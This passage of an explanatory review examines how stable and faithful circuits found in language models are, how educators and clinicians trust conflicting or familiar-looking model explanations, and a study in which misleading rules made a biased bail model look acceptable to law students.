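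To see how circuits change, the researchers bootstrapped each dataset 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each resample. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, the same overlap as two seven-connection circuits that share five connections.

That average covers eight combinations of model and task. The lowest overlap was 0.33, for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, and the highest was 1.00, for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuit with the perfect score apparently consists of a single connection, which makes the score less impressive. The average for the other seven combinations is 0.50. Méloux and co-authors tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and none of those seven reaches it.

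Many of these circuits also described the model poorly. On indirect objects and subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits gave a different output from the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the GPT-2 small circuits. On Greater-Than, the figure for the Llama circuits was 21%. When a circuit fails to match the model on most prompts, its instability is weak evidence about how the model does the task.

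### From a sum to a median

The settings can matter more than the data. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 connections when they summed the scores and patched in average signals, and one of 10 when they took the median score and patched in signals from the altered prompt. The two circuits shared 3 of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this, since the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

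A third circuit helps separate the effects of the two changes. It used the sum with signals from the altered prompt, and its overlap with the larger circuit was 0.571, or 16/28, so all 16 of its connections were among the larger circuit's 28. Changing the patched signals therefore only removed connections, and the switch to the median must have added most of the new ones. A sum can rank a connection highly if it matters a lot on a few prompts, while a median ignores such a connection. On subject-verb agreement in the same model, switching to the median had little effect, and all 21 connections found with it were among the 25 found with the sum.

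The two Greater-Than circuits were too similar in faithfulness to the full model to tell which was better. The circuit with 28 connections disagreed with the model on 19% of prompts, and the circuit with 10 connections disagreed on 20%.

Méloux and colleagues also varied many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, so all the circuits came from a small part of the network. But about half of those 464 appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%. They point out that their overlap measure treats every connection as equally important, so the circuits could share a stable core even though most of their connections vary.

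### Two groups of templates

Wu and colleagues looked for structure in the variation by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. They ran CEAP in GPT-2 small on each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts built from different templates. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, and in another small model, Pythia-160M. For Greater-Than, where the templates differ only in the decade of the starting year, most circuits changed gradually instead of forming separate groups.

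The agreement templates differ both in wording and in which noun changes between the original and altered prompts. In some, the first noun changes, as in "The teacher from the schools" and "The teachers from the schools". In others, the last word changes, as in "The teachers that the parent" and "The teachers that the parents". When the last word changes, the information about whether the noun is singular or plural is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. When an earlier noun changes, attention heads have to carry that information forward. Different connections would then get high scores even if the model used the same rule for agreement in both cases. This may explain the two groups, since the experiment did not vary the changed noun's position separately from the template.

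Wu and her co-authors conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. Their results give some reason to doubt this, since the circuits for the agreement task's 30 templates formed only two groups. A task with endlessly many phrasings may still have a limited number of circuits.

Wu and colleagues also tried one prompt's circuit on another prompt. The two circuits had 712 and 754 connections and an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the intended verb form by 0.12, and that prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07. With the first prompt's circuit, the model favoured the other form by 0.22. They interpret this as the circuit pushing the output the wrong way. However, every connection outside the circuit carries its signal from the altered prompt, which should favour the other form. The model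 would therefore also favour the other form if the circuit did nothing. To show that the circuit pushed the output the wrong way, they would have to show that the result was below the altered prompt's own value, which their comparison doesn't include.

Training a model with most of its weights set to zero tends to produce smaller circuits, so it might force the model to use one circuit for all templates. Wu and her co-authors tested this on models trained to write code. In a task about closing quotation marks, the overlap between templates was 0.31 to 0.34 in sparse models with different numbers of nonzero weights, compared with 0.37 in a dense model of similar design. Among the sparse models, overlap rose with sparsity, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, so the rise is not clear evidence that the templates shared a mechanism.

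### Why paraphrasing looked mild in one study

When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.56 when they resampled the data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the two separate groups in the study by Wu and colleagues, because the studies compared different things.

Méloux et al. compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which usually mix several templates. In the invented example above, every dataset with equal numbers of the two prompt types gives the circuit A, B and C. Rewording the prompts does not change this circuit as long as the mixture and the scores stay the same. The circuit for a single prompt would be A, B and D for type 1 and A, C and D for type 2.

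The tasks also differed. The paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, the task with the two clearly separated groups, because that task's prompts are so simple. A paraphrase may keep the order of the names or the position of the altered word, while a new template can change them.

The paraphrasing test left out a task, which also affects the comparison with resampling. On the five combinations of model and task it covered, the average overlap for resampled data was only 0.43. But the datasets probably differed in other ways too. On indirect objects, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of resampled prompts and only 16% of paraphrased ones, a much larger gap than rewording would be expected to cause. The figures therefore don't establish that circuits change less when prompts are reworded than when they are resampled.

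### Is variation in faithfulness harmless?

A circuit can match the model well on average and still appear to fail badly on some prompts. Switching between the altered and the original prompt changes the model's output. Faithfulness is usually defined as the change when only the circuit's connections can respond, divided by the full model's change. Unfaithfulness is the distance of this ratio from 1.

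Wu and colleagues argue that the extreme values come mostly from the division. Two invented prompts show how.

| | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Unfaithfulness | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Weak effect | 0.002 | 0.042 | 20 | 0.04 |

The circuit misses by the same amount on both prompts, but its unfaithfulness is 200 times larger on the second.

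Their data show this pattern for one agreement template in GPT-2 small. They gave each prompt its own circuit of about 826 connections, so averaging over prompts could not have caused the pattern. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. Unfaithfulness was generally highest where the full model's change was smallest, although the absolute gap tended to grow with that change.

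They explain the pattern by what they call selective contribution scaling. The most important connections score much lower on a prompt with a weak effect than on one with a strong effect, but minor connections score only slightly lower. A circuit of fixed size therefore contains a smaller share of the total score on the weak-effect prompt.

The argument explains why a value of 20 shouldn't cause alarm, but "largely benign" goes too far. By the researchers' own account, the circuit leaves out relatively more of the computation on weak prompts. An absolute gap of 0.04 can also change the answer if the model prefers one verb by only 0.01. The pattern is less regular for Greater-Than, where the gap first grows with the size of the effect and then shrinks, and the researchers restricted that comparison to the lower 70% of the range. Division also can't explain why the Llama circuits disagreed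 with the full model on most prompts, because that measure only counts how often the outputs differ.

To summarize a dataset, they prefer to add up the changes over all prompts before dividing. This stops weak prompts from dominating, but it lets errors cancel. In the table, both columns of changes add up to 0.402, so the circuit gets a perfect score even though it is wrong on both prompts. Reporting the average absolute gap as well would reveal the errors without dividing by tiny numbers.

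### One mechanism or several?

Two circuits for the same task may differ because the model uses separate mechanisms for different prompts, because several circuits can represent one mechanism equally well, or because the scores contain errors. Testing a circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it can help distinguish these explanations. The circuit should fail if the model uses a separate mechanism for those prompts, and work if the mechanism is the same.

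Some of the instability of EAP-IG circuits comes from errors in its approximate scores. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, one template at a time. With the same models and prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. But CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, so a more stable circuit isn't necessarily better.

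The best evidence that many circuits can share one mechanism comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models process rare and common words differently in a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. In each of five Pythia models, the researchers found three circuits for each of four word-frequency bands and a control set, for a total of 75 circuits.

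They used ACDC, a slower method that goes through the connections and removes each one whose patching barely changes the output. If two connections carry the same information, the method can remove either of them, but not both. A small difference in the data can then decide which one stays.

The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal signals between bands did not disrupt the computation. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band also differed but did the same job. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

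To check that their tests could have found separate mechanisms if there were any, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network, and the circuit tests detected the difference. The main test could still miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. It also shows only that the mechanism doesn't depend on word frequency, so each frequency band could contain the same mixture of several mechanisms.

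Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the method removed. In this study, that raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Accuracy also depended on the method used to find the circuit. In the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. The researchers suggest that choosing the top-scoring connections one by one can leave them disconnected from each other.

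Evidence also suggests that models use separate mechanisms for prompts with different structures. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for indirect object prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups by wording. Their method, ACC++, works from a single run of the model and uses no altered prompts, so the choice of altered prompt can't have created these groups.

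The method also identifies the signals that make an attention head focus on a particular word. In GPT-2 small, the same head helps output the correct name in both groups, but it receives different signals. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four other heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal can't pick it out, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. They compared the signals but, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, did not test whether a circuit from one group works on the other.

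Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran such tests in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two larger models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then tested the circuits on prompts from other variants and counted a failure when faithfulness fell by more than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts.

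| Result of swapping circuits | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit works | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit works | 7 | 0.45 |

In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Such a large drop is hard to explain as two versions of the same circuit. But the only clear cases of separate mechanisms in the table are the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's variant. When only one circuit works on the other's variant, it may contain everything that variant needs and more.

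Pairs of circuits that worked when swapped in both directions had almost the same median overlap as pairs that worked in only one, so comparing connections reveals little about whether a swap will work. This supports Bayat Makou and colleagues on the need for swapping tests. The two studies found different things but don't contradict each other, because changing how common a word is leaves the copying rule alone, while changing its position can alter the steps needed to find it. Whether circuits can be swapped probably depends on the task and on what changes between the prompts.

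### Grouping prompts before averaging

A circuit can also have high faithfulness while mixing different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined prompts from two unrelated tasks, simple addition and the questions about boxes, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each circuit contained the top 5% of connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
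|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts matched or beat the specialised ones on both tasks. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. Someone who had only the mixed circuit could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model adds numbers and looks up boxes in the same way. Connections A, B and C in the invented example illustrate the same situation.

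The remedy proposed by Rai and colleagues, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before averaging. It scores every connection for each prompt, then clusters prompts with similar patterns of scores. An ordinary method such as EAP-IG then finds one circuit per group. The procedure needs no labels for the task or variant. Rai and colleagues report that, across four tasks and three models, the groups' circuits differed in which prompts they described well, and they treat the groups as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms.

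That caution is justified because clusters of attributions need not correspond to strategies, as the two horse groups with the same copyright tag showed. Prompts could form separate groups because their effects differ in strength or because the altered word is in a different place. Wu and colleagues remove differences in strength by ranking the connections within each prompt by absolute score before comparing prompts. This also discards the signs, so a connection that helps on one prompt and hurts on another looks the same on both.

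An analyst can check the groups by testing each group's circuit on prompts that belong to the other groups and were left out of the clustering. If the circuits work equally well on every group, the groups probably don't reflect different mechanisms. The analyst can also cluster the same prompts again with a different kind of altered prompt, to see whether the original kind created the groups.

Franco and colleagues cluster the circuits of individual prompts instead of averaging scores across prompts. They represent each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. ACC++ found this circuit for a real prompt, whereas an average may not match the circuit of any prompt. Because ACC++ needs no altered prompts, it could also work on ordinary text that has no natural altered version. But it explains only where attention heads attend, and doesn't trace what caused an MLP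 block to produce a signal.

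## Educators shown conflicting explanations of the same student

A researcher who gets two different explanations can retrain the model, rerun the explainer or edit the input, but a teacher with a student who may need help usually has only the explanations. In *Trusting the Explainers* (2023), 26 university educators reviewed LIME and SHAP explanations of student success and did not agree on which were most trustworthy. In her thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), Vinitra Swamy later studied how much inconsistency experts accept before they stop trusting a model.

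She and seven co-authors interviewed 20 learning scientists, who research how people learn. Five interviews were pilots, which left 15 participants from Switzerland, Brazil, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States. All of them taught and did research and had more than five years' experience, and nearly all worked at universities.

### How much consistency matters in three jobs

The experts first imagined themselves in three jobs and rated how important consistent explanations would be in each, from 1 to 5.

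| Imagined job | Use of the explanations | Importance of consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor with one student | Once a week, to personalise lessons | 3.66 |
| Middle-school teacher with 30 students | Four times a week, to help groups of 5 to 10 | 4.53 |
| Principal of a school with 200 students | Once a semester, to set policy | 4.8 |

They also rated four other qualities: whether explanations arrive in real time, describe the model faithfully, suggest an action and are easy to understand. Across the three jobs, consistency scored only 0.105 points higher than the other qualities on average. The 15 experts gave consistency 45 ratings in all, and lowering five of them by one point would erase that lead.

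The gap between the tutor and the principal is much larger. A tutor can check an odd explanation against what they know about the student, but a principal often can't. The jobs also differ in how often explanations arrive and what decisions depend on them, so the ratings don't show which of these differences matters.

### The same reasons from assistants and from models

In the main part of the interview, the experts imagined teaching a course with more than 100 students, too many to know individually, and wanting to find struggling students to support and strong ones to give advanced material. In one round, the information came from two teaching assistants who met the students weekly in small groups. In the other, it came from two machine-learning models. Swamy and her co-authors told the experts that the models had the same information as the assistants, shared one architecture and were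 both 96.65% accurate. Both rounds used the same three students and the same reasons.

| Student | The two predictions | The two sets of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both say the student is struggling | Slightly different |
| 2 | The same | Completely different, with the second set easier to act on |
| 3 | Different | Different |

For each student, the experts said how believable the situation was, whether they trusted one source, both or neither, and which reasons they would act on.

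All 15 experts found it believable that two assistants could agree that student 1 was struggling but give different reasons. Three could not imagine this happening with two models of the same architecture. On average, the experts trusted fewer models with each successive student. The number dropped considerably at student 2, even though the models still agreed about the student and only their explanations differed. The experts trusted the same average number of assistants for all three students, even when the assistants disagreed about whether student 3 needed help.

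These averages can hide differences among the experts. An average of one trusted model could mean that everyone trusted one, or that half trusted both and half trusted neither. Some experts found the models unusable if they disagreed at all, while others still valued the models' accuracy and objectivity until the disagreement became severe.

The three sceptics were wrong about what models can do. For the same chapter of the thesis, Swamy and her co-authors trained sets of five neural networks to predict who would pass an online course, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. On a digital signal processing course, the networks had an average balanced accuracy of 0.98. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on students who pass and the accuracy on those who fail. The researchers explained each network with a method that looks for the smallest change in a student's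 behaviour that would change the prediction. Time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0 in one network and 0.34 in another. Rerunning the explainer on a single network changed the importance scores much less.

They also tried adversarial training, which also trains the network on examples slightly altered to fool it. On the same course, this cut the share of features that the explainer scored as important from 18% to 5% and made the scores vary less between seeds, with no loss of accuracy. The benefit did not extend to LIME and SHAP, whose scores became more variable on a linear algebra course.

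### Reasons the experts would act on

Experts could choose from up to four reasons per student. For student 1 they chose more than two on average, so they often combined reasons from both sources. They chose fewer reasons when the explanations diverged more, whether the reasons came from assistants or models. They chose somewhat more reasons from assistants than from models, but the error bars overlap.

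Few correct answers and few attempted problems were the two most popular reasons in both rounds. Late homework came third for the assistants, and not reviewing practice materials came third for the models. Experts rarely chose quick answers, frequent participation in class or absence from group discussions. A teacher can assign more problems to a student who has attempted few, but a quick answer might mean either mastery or guessing.

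The thesis used Student 2 to test whether experts prefer explanations that suggest an action. Eleven of the 15 experts trusted the second assistant, whose reasons were easier to act on, and the thesis concludes that experts generally prefer such explanations. But experts could trust both assistants, so some of the eleven may have had no preference. Only 16 of the 31 reasons they chose to act on came from the second assistant. If both assistants offered the same number of reasons, choosing at random would give about the same split. More than five experts also said they liked quantitative reasons, which they could check for themselves.

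Experts did not always take their reasons from sources they trusted. In the assistants' round, about 80% of the reasons they chose came from an assistant they trusted. In the models' round, they sometimes acted on reasons from a model they had not said they trusted.

### Why the assistants kept the experts' trust

At the end, the interviewers asked the experts why they trusted assistants and models differently. About 70% mentioned human qualities, such as a personal connection with students, and 30% mentioned empathy. A third said their trust would depend on knowing the assistant. Just over a third called models objective and assistants subjective, but they split evenly on whether objectivity was an advantage. One expert said they would "tolerate more error margin to humans than models".

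Six experts said that models lacked a complete picture of the student, although the interviewers had told them that both sources had the same information. The assistants' reasons had the same wording as the models', but many experts assumed that the assistants knew more, which weakens the comparison. A few pointed out that an assistant can give further details when asked, which would be a sensible reason to trust the assistant more.

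The thesis connects the results with algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans on average. It suggests that educators could treat differences between models like differences between two teachers, who may interpret the same student in different but valid ways. That comparison doesn't suit the networks in the thesis, because they differ only in their random starting weights, whereas teachers draw on different experience. The conflict is mainly evidence that the data don't determine which behaviour matters, so it is appropriate for a teacher to lose some trust in the explanations.

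### What 15 interviews can support

The thesis concludes that experts trusted the assistants "significantly more" than the models, but it reports no significance test. With 15 participants, each person accounts for almost seven percentage points. The study supports the claim that some experienced educators hold models to a stricter standard, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many do or how much stricter they are.

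The experts apparently saw the assistants first and the models second, with the three students in order of increasing conflict. The order of the students can't by itself explain why trust fell only for the models. But by the second round the experts had already seen each conflict once, which may have made them more critical. For student 3, the predictions differed as well as the reasons, so student 2 is better evidence about explanations.

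All the cases were hypothetical, and the accuracy of 96.65% was generous. The imagined models were for a flipped classroom, where students study online before class. The networks that Swamy and her co-authors trained for two real flipped courses had balanced accuracies of only 0.67 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. A teacher using those networks would have good reason to doubt their predictions before seeing any explanation.

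The interviews also measured trust by asking about it, as user studies usually do according to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), which measured how often people relied on the system instead. What people say and what they do can differ. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it accounted for only 18% of the variation. (The study also reports negative correlations within each type of explanation, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure.)

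In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied explanations that changed when developers updated a model. The changes did not affect how often people followed the model's advice, but they could affect the trust people reported, partly by changing how well the explanations matched what people already knew. The educators' falling trust may therefore overstate how much conflicting explanations would change their decisions about real students.

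### Contradictions in a chatbot's answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did measure what people decided. They recruited 308 US adults online, who were not domain experts. The explanations were paragraphs of text, not feature scores, and gave reasons why an answer was correct, which may not be how the language model arrived at it.

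Each participant answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

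Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether or not its answer was correct. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2% for correct answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues found contradictions, which they had not planted, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. One of these, the Brazil explanation, supported the answer "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts only about half of the continent's people in Brazil. The table compares all the wrong answers, with and without sources.

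| Explanation of the wrong answer | Responses | Agreed with Theta | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 616 | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| Consistent | 461 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Contradictory | 155 | 69.7% | 30.3% |

Participants agreed less often when the explanation was contradictory than when it was consistent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Even so, seven in ten participants with a contradictory explanation accepted the wrong answer. Agreement was only slightly lower than with no explanation, so the contradictions mainly cancelled the extra agreement that a consistent explanation produced.

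A careful reader could also work out the correct answer from each of the three contradictions. The second explanation claimed that skin contains more water than lungs but listed 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third claimed that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned the echidna. By contrast, two conflicting sets of feature scores don't show which one is right. There were only three such questions, so people may also have doubted these answers for other reasons.

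The analysis compares responses by whether the explanation contained a contradiction, not by whether the reader noticed it. Some participants clearly noticed, since 19 wrote that they disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. In an earlier study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and those who noticed inconsistencies often asked further questions. One participant got two different years for Tesla's first car, checked the details in three more exchanges and reached the correct answer.

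Lower reliance was clearly an improvement in this experiment, because every answer with a contradictory explanation was wrong. The experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject correct answers. The educators' scenarios had no correct answer to check against, so we can't tell whether their loss of trust was justified. A student may well be struggling even if the explanations for two models' predictions are unrelated.

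### One student or two

Both studies looked at conflict within a single case, either between two explanations of one student or between statements about one question. When a feature counts differently in two separate cases, both explanations can be correct. Suppose a model predicts the risk of failing a course, and the number of video replays raises the predicted risk for Ana but lowers it for Ben. This may be an interaction, where replays are a sign of confusion when quiz marks are low and of diligence when they are high. Or more replays may always mean higher risk, and Ana replays more than average while Ben replays less.

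| What the teacher sees | Can both be correct? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one explainer on Ana's prediction | No, apart from small sampling errors | More samples |
| Two explainers applied to Ana's prediction | Yes, if they measure different things | Choosing the one that fits the question |
| Explanations of Ana from two trained models | Yes, each for its own model | Finding out which model the school uses |
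| Opposite scores for Ana and Ben from one model | Yes | Comparing their feature values and looking for interactions |
| Contradictory facts in a chatbot's answer | No | Checking the facts |

The high ratings for consistency and the falling trust may concern different problems, because the word "consistency" covers several. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023) lists consistency as one of five requirements for explanations and defines it as holding "across similar instances or contexts". Swamy's interviews took their list of qualities partly from this position paper. Experts who rated consistency at up to 4.8 may have been thinking of similar students getting similar explanations, but the scenarios then tested conflicting explanations of a single student.

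Consistency across similar cases can also conflict with accuracy, another of the five requirements. In the small model solved by hand earlier, $x_2$ correctly had opposite scores in two examples that differed only in $x_3$. An explainer that gave $x_2$ similar scores in both examples would misdescribe the model.

InterpretCC, the model that Swamy, Frej and Käser propose, doesn't remove this kind of variation either. It selects a small set of features for each example and uses only those to make the prediction. They call its explanations consistent because the same learned parts of the network handle each example. A teacher who asks twice about Ana should therefore get the same features, unless someone retrains the network. But the features can differ between Ana and Ben, because InterpretCC is meant to adapt to each student.

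### Few direct tests of variation across cases

Few studies seem to have tested how people react when the same feature is given different weight in two cases. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) states in its literature review that trust can fall when near-identical inputs get different explanations, but it cites no experiment for this. *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* varied the style of a chatbot's responses, such as their length and structure, between tasks for 31 graduate students, but it doesn't address feature scores.

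The closest work is *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), which points out that attributions are hard to follow because they vary between examples. It instead shows users a factor multiplied by the feature's value. If a model adds \$17,000 to a house's price per bathroom, three bathrooms contribute \$51,000. In the loan model, both applicants would see the same 4 points per inquiry, so the sign flip would no longer look like a change of rule.

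When the rule changes, their method shows the usual factor first and then the adjustment. In their example, a bathroom adds \$17,000 in most houses and another \$51,000 in the minority of larger ones. In user studies, they compared this format with one explanation for all houses, a separate explanation for each group, and a new explanation for every house. The studies measured how well people understood and remembered the explanations. This is useful for design, but it doesn't show whether people trust a model less when they see a factor change.

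Dix, Turchi and colleagues suggest in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* either keeping explanations consistent over time or pointing out when and why an earlier one seems to conflict with a current decision. For Ana and Ben, the second approach might mean a note that replays raise Ana's risk because her quiz marks are low. To test whether such a note helps, researchers could show teachers one fixed model's explanations for pairs of students, where a feature has the same sign for both students in some pairs and opposite signs in others. Half of the teachers would also see the reason for the difference. The researchers would have to include both correct and incorrect predictions to tell justified doubt from a general loss of trust.

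## Doctors who judge an explanation by whether it matches what they know

Doctors can compare an explanation with what they know about a disease. This is a good test of a model only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what the model did. A heat map that highlights the diseased part of a lung will look right to a doctor even if the model based its prediction on something else.

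In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested how much trust depends on faithfulness and how much on alignment, their word for agreement with prior knowledge. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to assess image classifiers. Participants classified each image themselves, then saw an explanation of a model's prediction and rated the model from +2 (recommend) to −2 (reject). The researchers told them that each prediction came from a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate.

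Each explanation consisted of a highlighted region and an F-score between 0 and 1, both made up by the researchers. The explanation is treated as a simple imitation of the model, as in LIME, and the F-score is the share of slightly altered inputs on which the two give the same or similar outputs. The researchers highlighted either the region that matters for the diagnosis (aligned) or an irrelevant one (unaligned), and set the F-score either very high (faithful, for example 0.95) or very low (unfaithful, for example 0.05). This gave four combinations.

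The main task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, which only the doctors could do. Two butterfly tasks served as controls. The researchers taught only the students how to tell male monarchs from females, so the students were the experts on that task. They taught both groups how to tell monarchs from viceroys. They analysed only experts who classified all four images of a task correctly and laypeople who classified all four incorrectly.

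The table shows how much each difference between explanations changed the average verdict. Asterisks mark results that stayed significant after a correction for 36 tests. (The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05/36 is about 0.0014, which is what the asterisks fit.)

| Change in verdict | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays | Taught students, butterfly sexes | Untaught doctors, butterfly sexes |
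|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned instead of unaligned, both faithful | +1.81* | +0.23 | +1.50* | −0.10 |
| Aligned instead of unaligned, both unfaithful | +1.11* | 0 | +1.05* | +0.25 |
| Faithful instead of unfaithful, both aligned | +0.82 | +0.32 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| Faithful instead of unfaithful, both unaligned | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.80* |

The experts clearly relied on alignment. The taught students did too, and the untaught doctors did not, so this reliance isn't specific to doctors. When all participants had learned the difference between the species, alignment raised their ratings by 0.95 to 1.63 points and faithfulness had little effect.

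The evidence that laypeople rely on faithfulness is much weaker. Only one of their four faithfulness comparisons is significant, in the butterfly task. On the X-rays, the students' verdicts barely changed with either property, although one student wrote that they had used the F-score because they couldn't judge the highlighted area.

Han and colleagues call the experts' behaviour a cognitive bias and say that laypeople focus on the right thing, which is only partly fair. If a faithful explanation highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray, the model is using that part, much as the horse classifier used the copyright tag, and a doctor should reject the model. The doctors' mistake is in the second row of the table, where they favoured the aligned explanation by 1.11 points even though neither explanation describes its model, so the highlighted region is no evidence about it. A high F-score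 isn't a reason to trust a model either, since an explanation can accurately describe a bad model.

### Clinicians who liked what they recognised

Clinicians react similarly to explanations from trained models. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The participants saw one patient's predicted risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, with three explanations. These were a SHAP bar chart of seven blood values, a table of counterfactuals (changes to the blood values that would lower the predicted risk), and an Anchors rule that used two of the values.

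Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. Ten said its chart agreed with their experience, often because it gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. This agreement reassured them, but ten participants also complained that the Anchors rule was too simple or only repeated what they knew.

Two senior cardiologists had checked that the case and the explanations were plausible before the interviews. The results therefore show how clinicians respond to a plausible explanation, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong one. The model was also only a prototype, based on 173 observations.

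In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American medical centres. Their model, trained on 284,302 admissions, predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five high-risk cases, participants ranked the five features they considered most important. They then saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule in random order, and could change their ranking after each one.

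Participants rated their agreement that the explanation had increased their trust on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also changed the rankings most, by an average of 0.81 features, followed by rules at 0.68 and counterfactuals at 0.54. An expert had confirmed that all five patients seemed to be at high risk, so the survey didn't test whether explanations also increase trust in false alarms. According to a review of earlier evidence in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but they don't necessarily help clinicians tell good advice from bad.

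### A familiar explanation of a bad model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built a model that experts would reject and then explained it in terms they would accept. They asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should use. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers built a model that did the opposite, and three sets of rules that imitated its predictions. Each set gave the same answer as the model for 97% to 99% of defendants in the test data. They then showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the sets of rules.

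| What the students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First imitation | No | No | 70% |
| Second imitation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third imitation | No | Yes | 88% |

The percentages are rough because each row covers only about ten students, but the differences are very large. The imitations can leave out race and gender because other features in the data are correlated with them. Changing only a defendant's race and rerunning the model can reveal this substitution, which can't be detected by counting matching predictions on real defendants. Six other students could ask how the model treated particular groups, and only one of them trusted it.

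### An unexpected sign in psychiatric records

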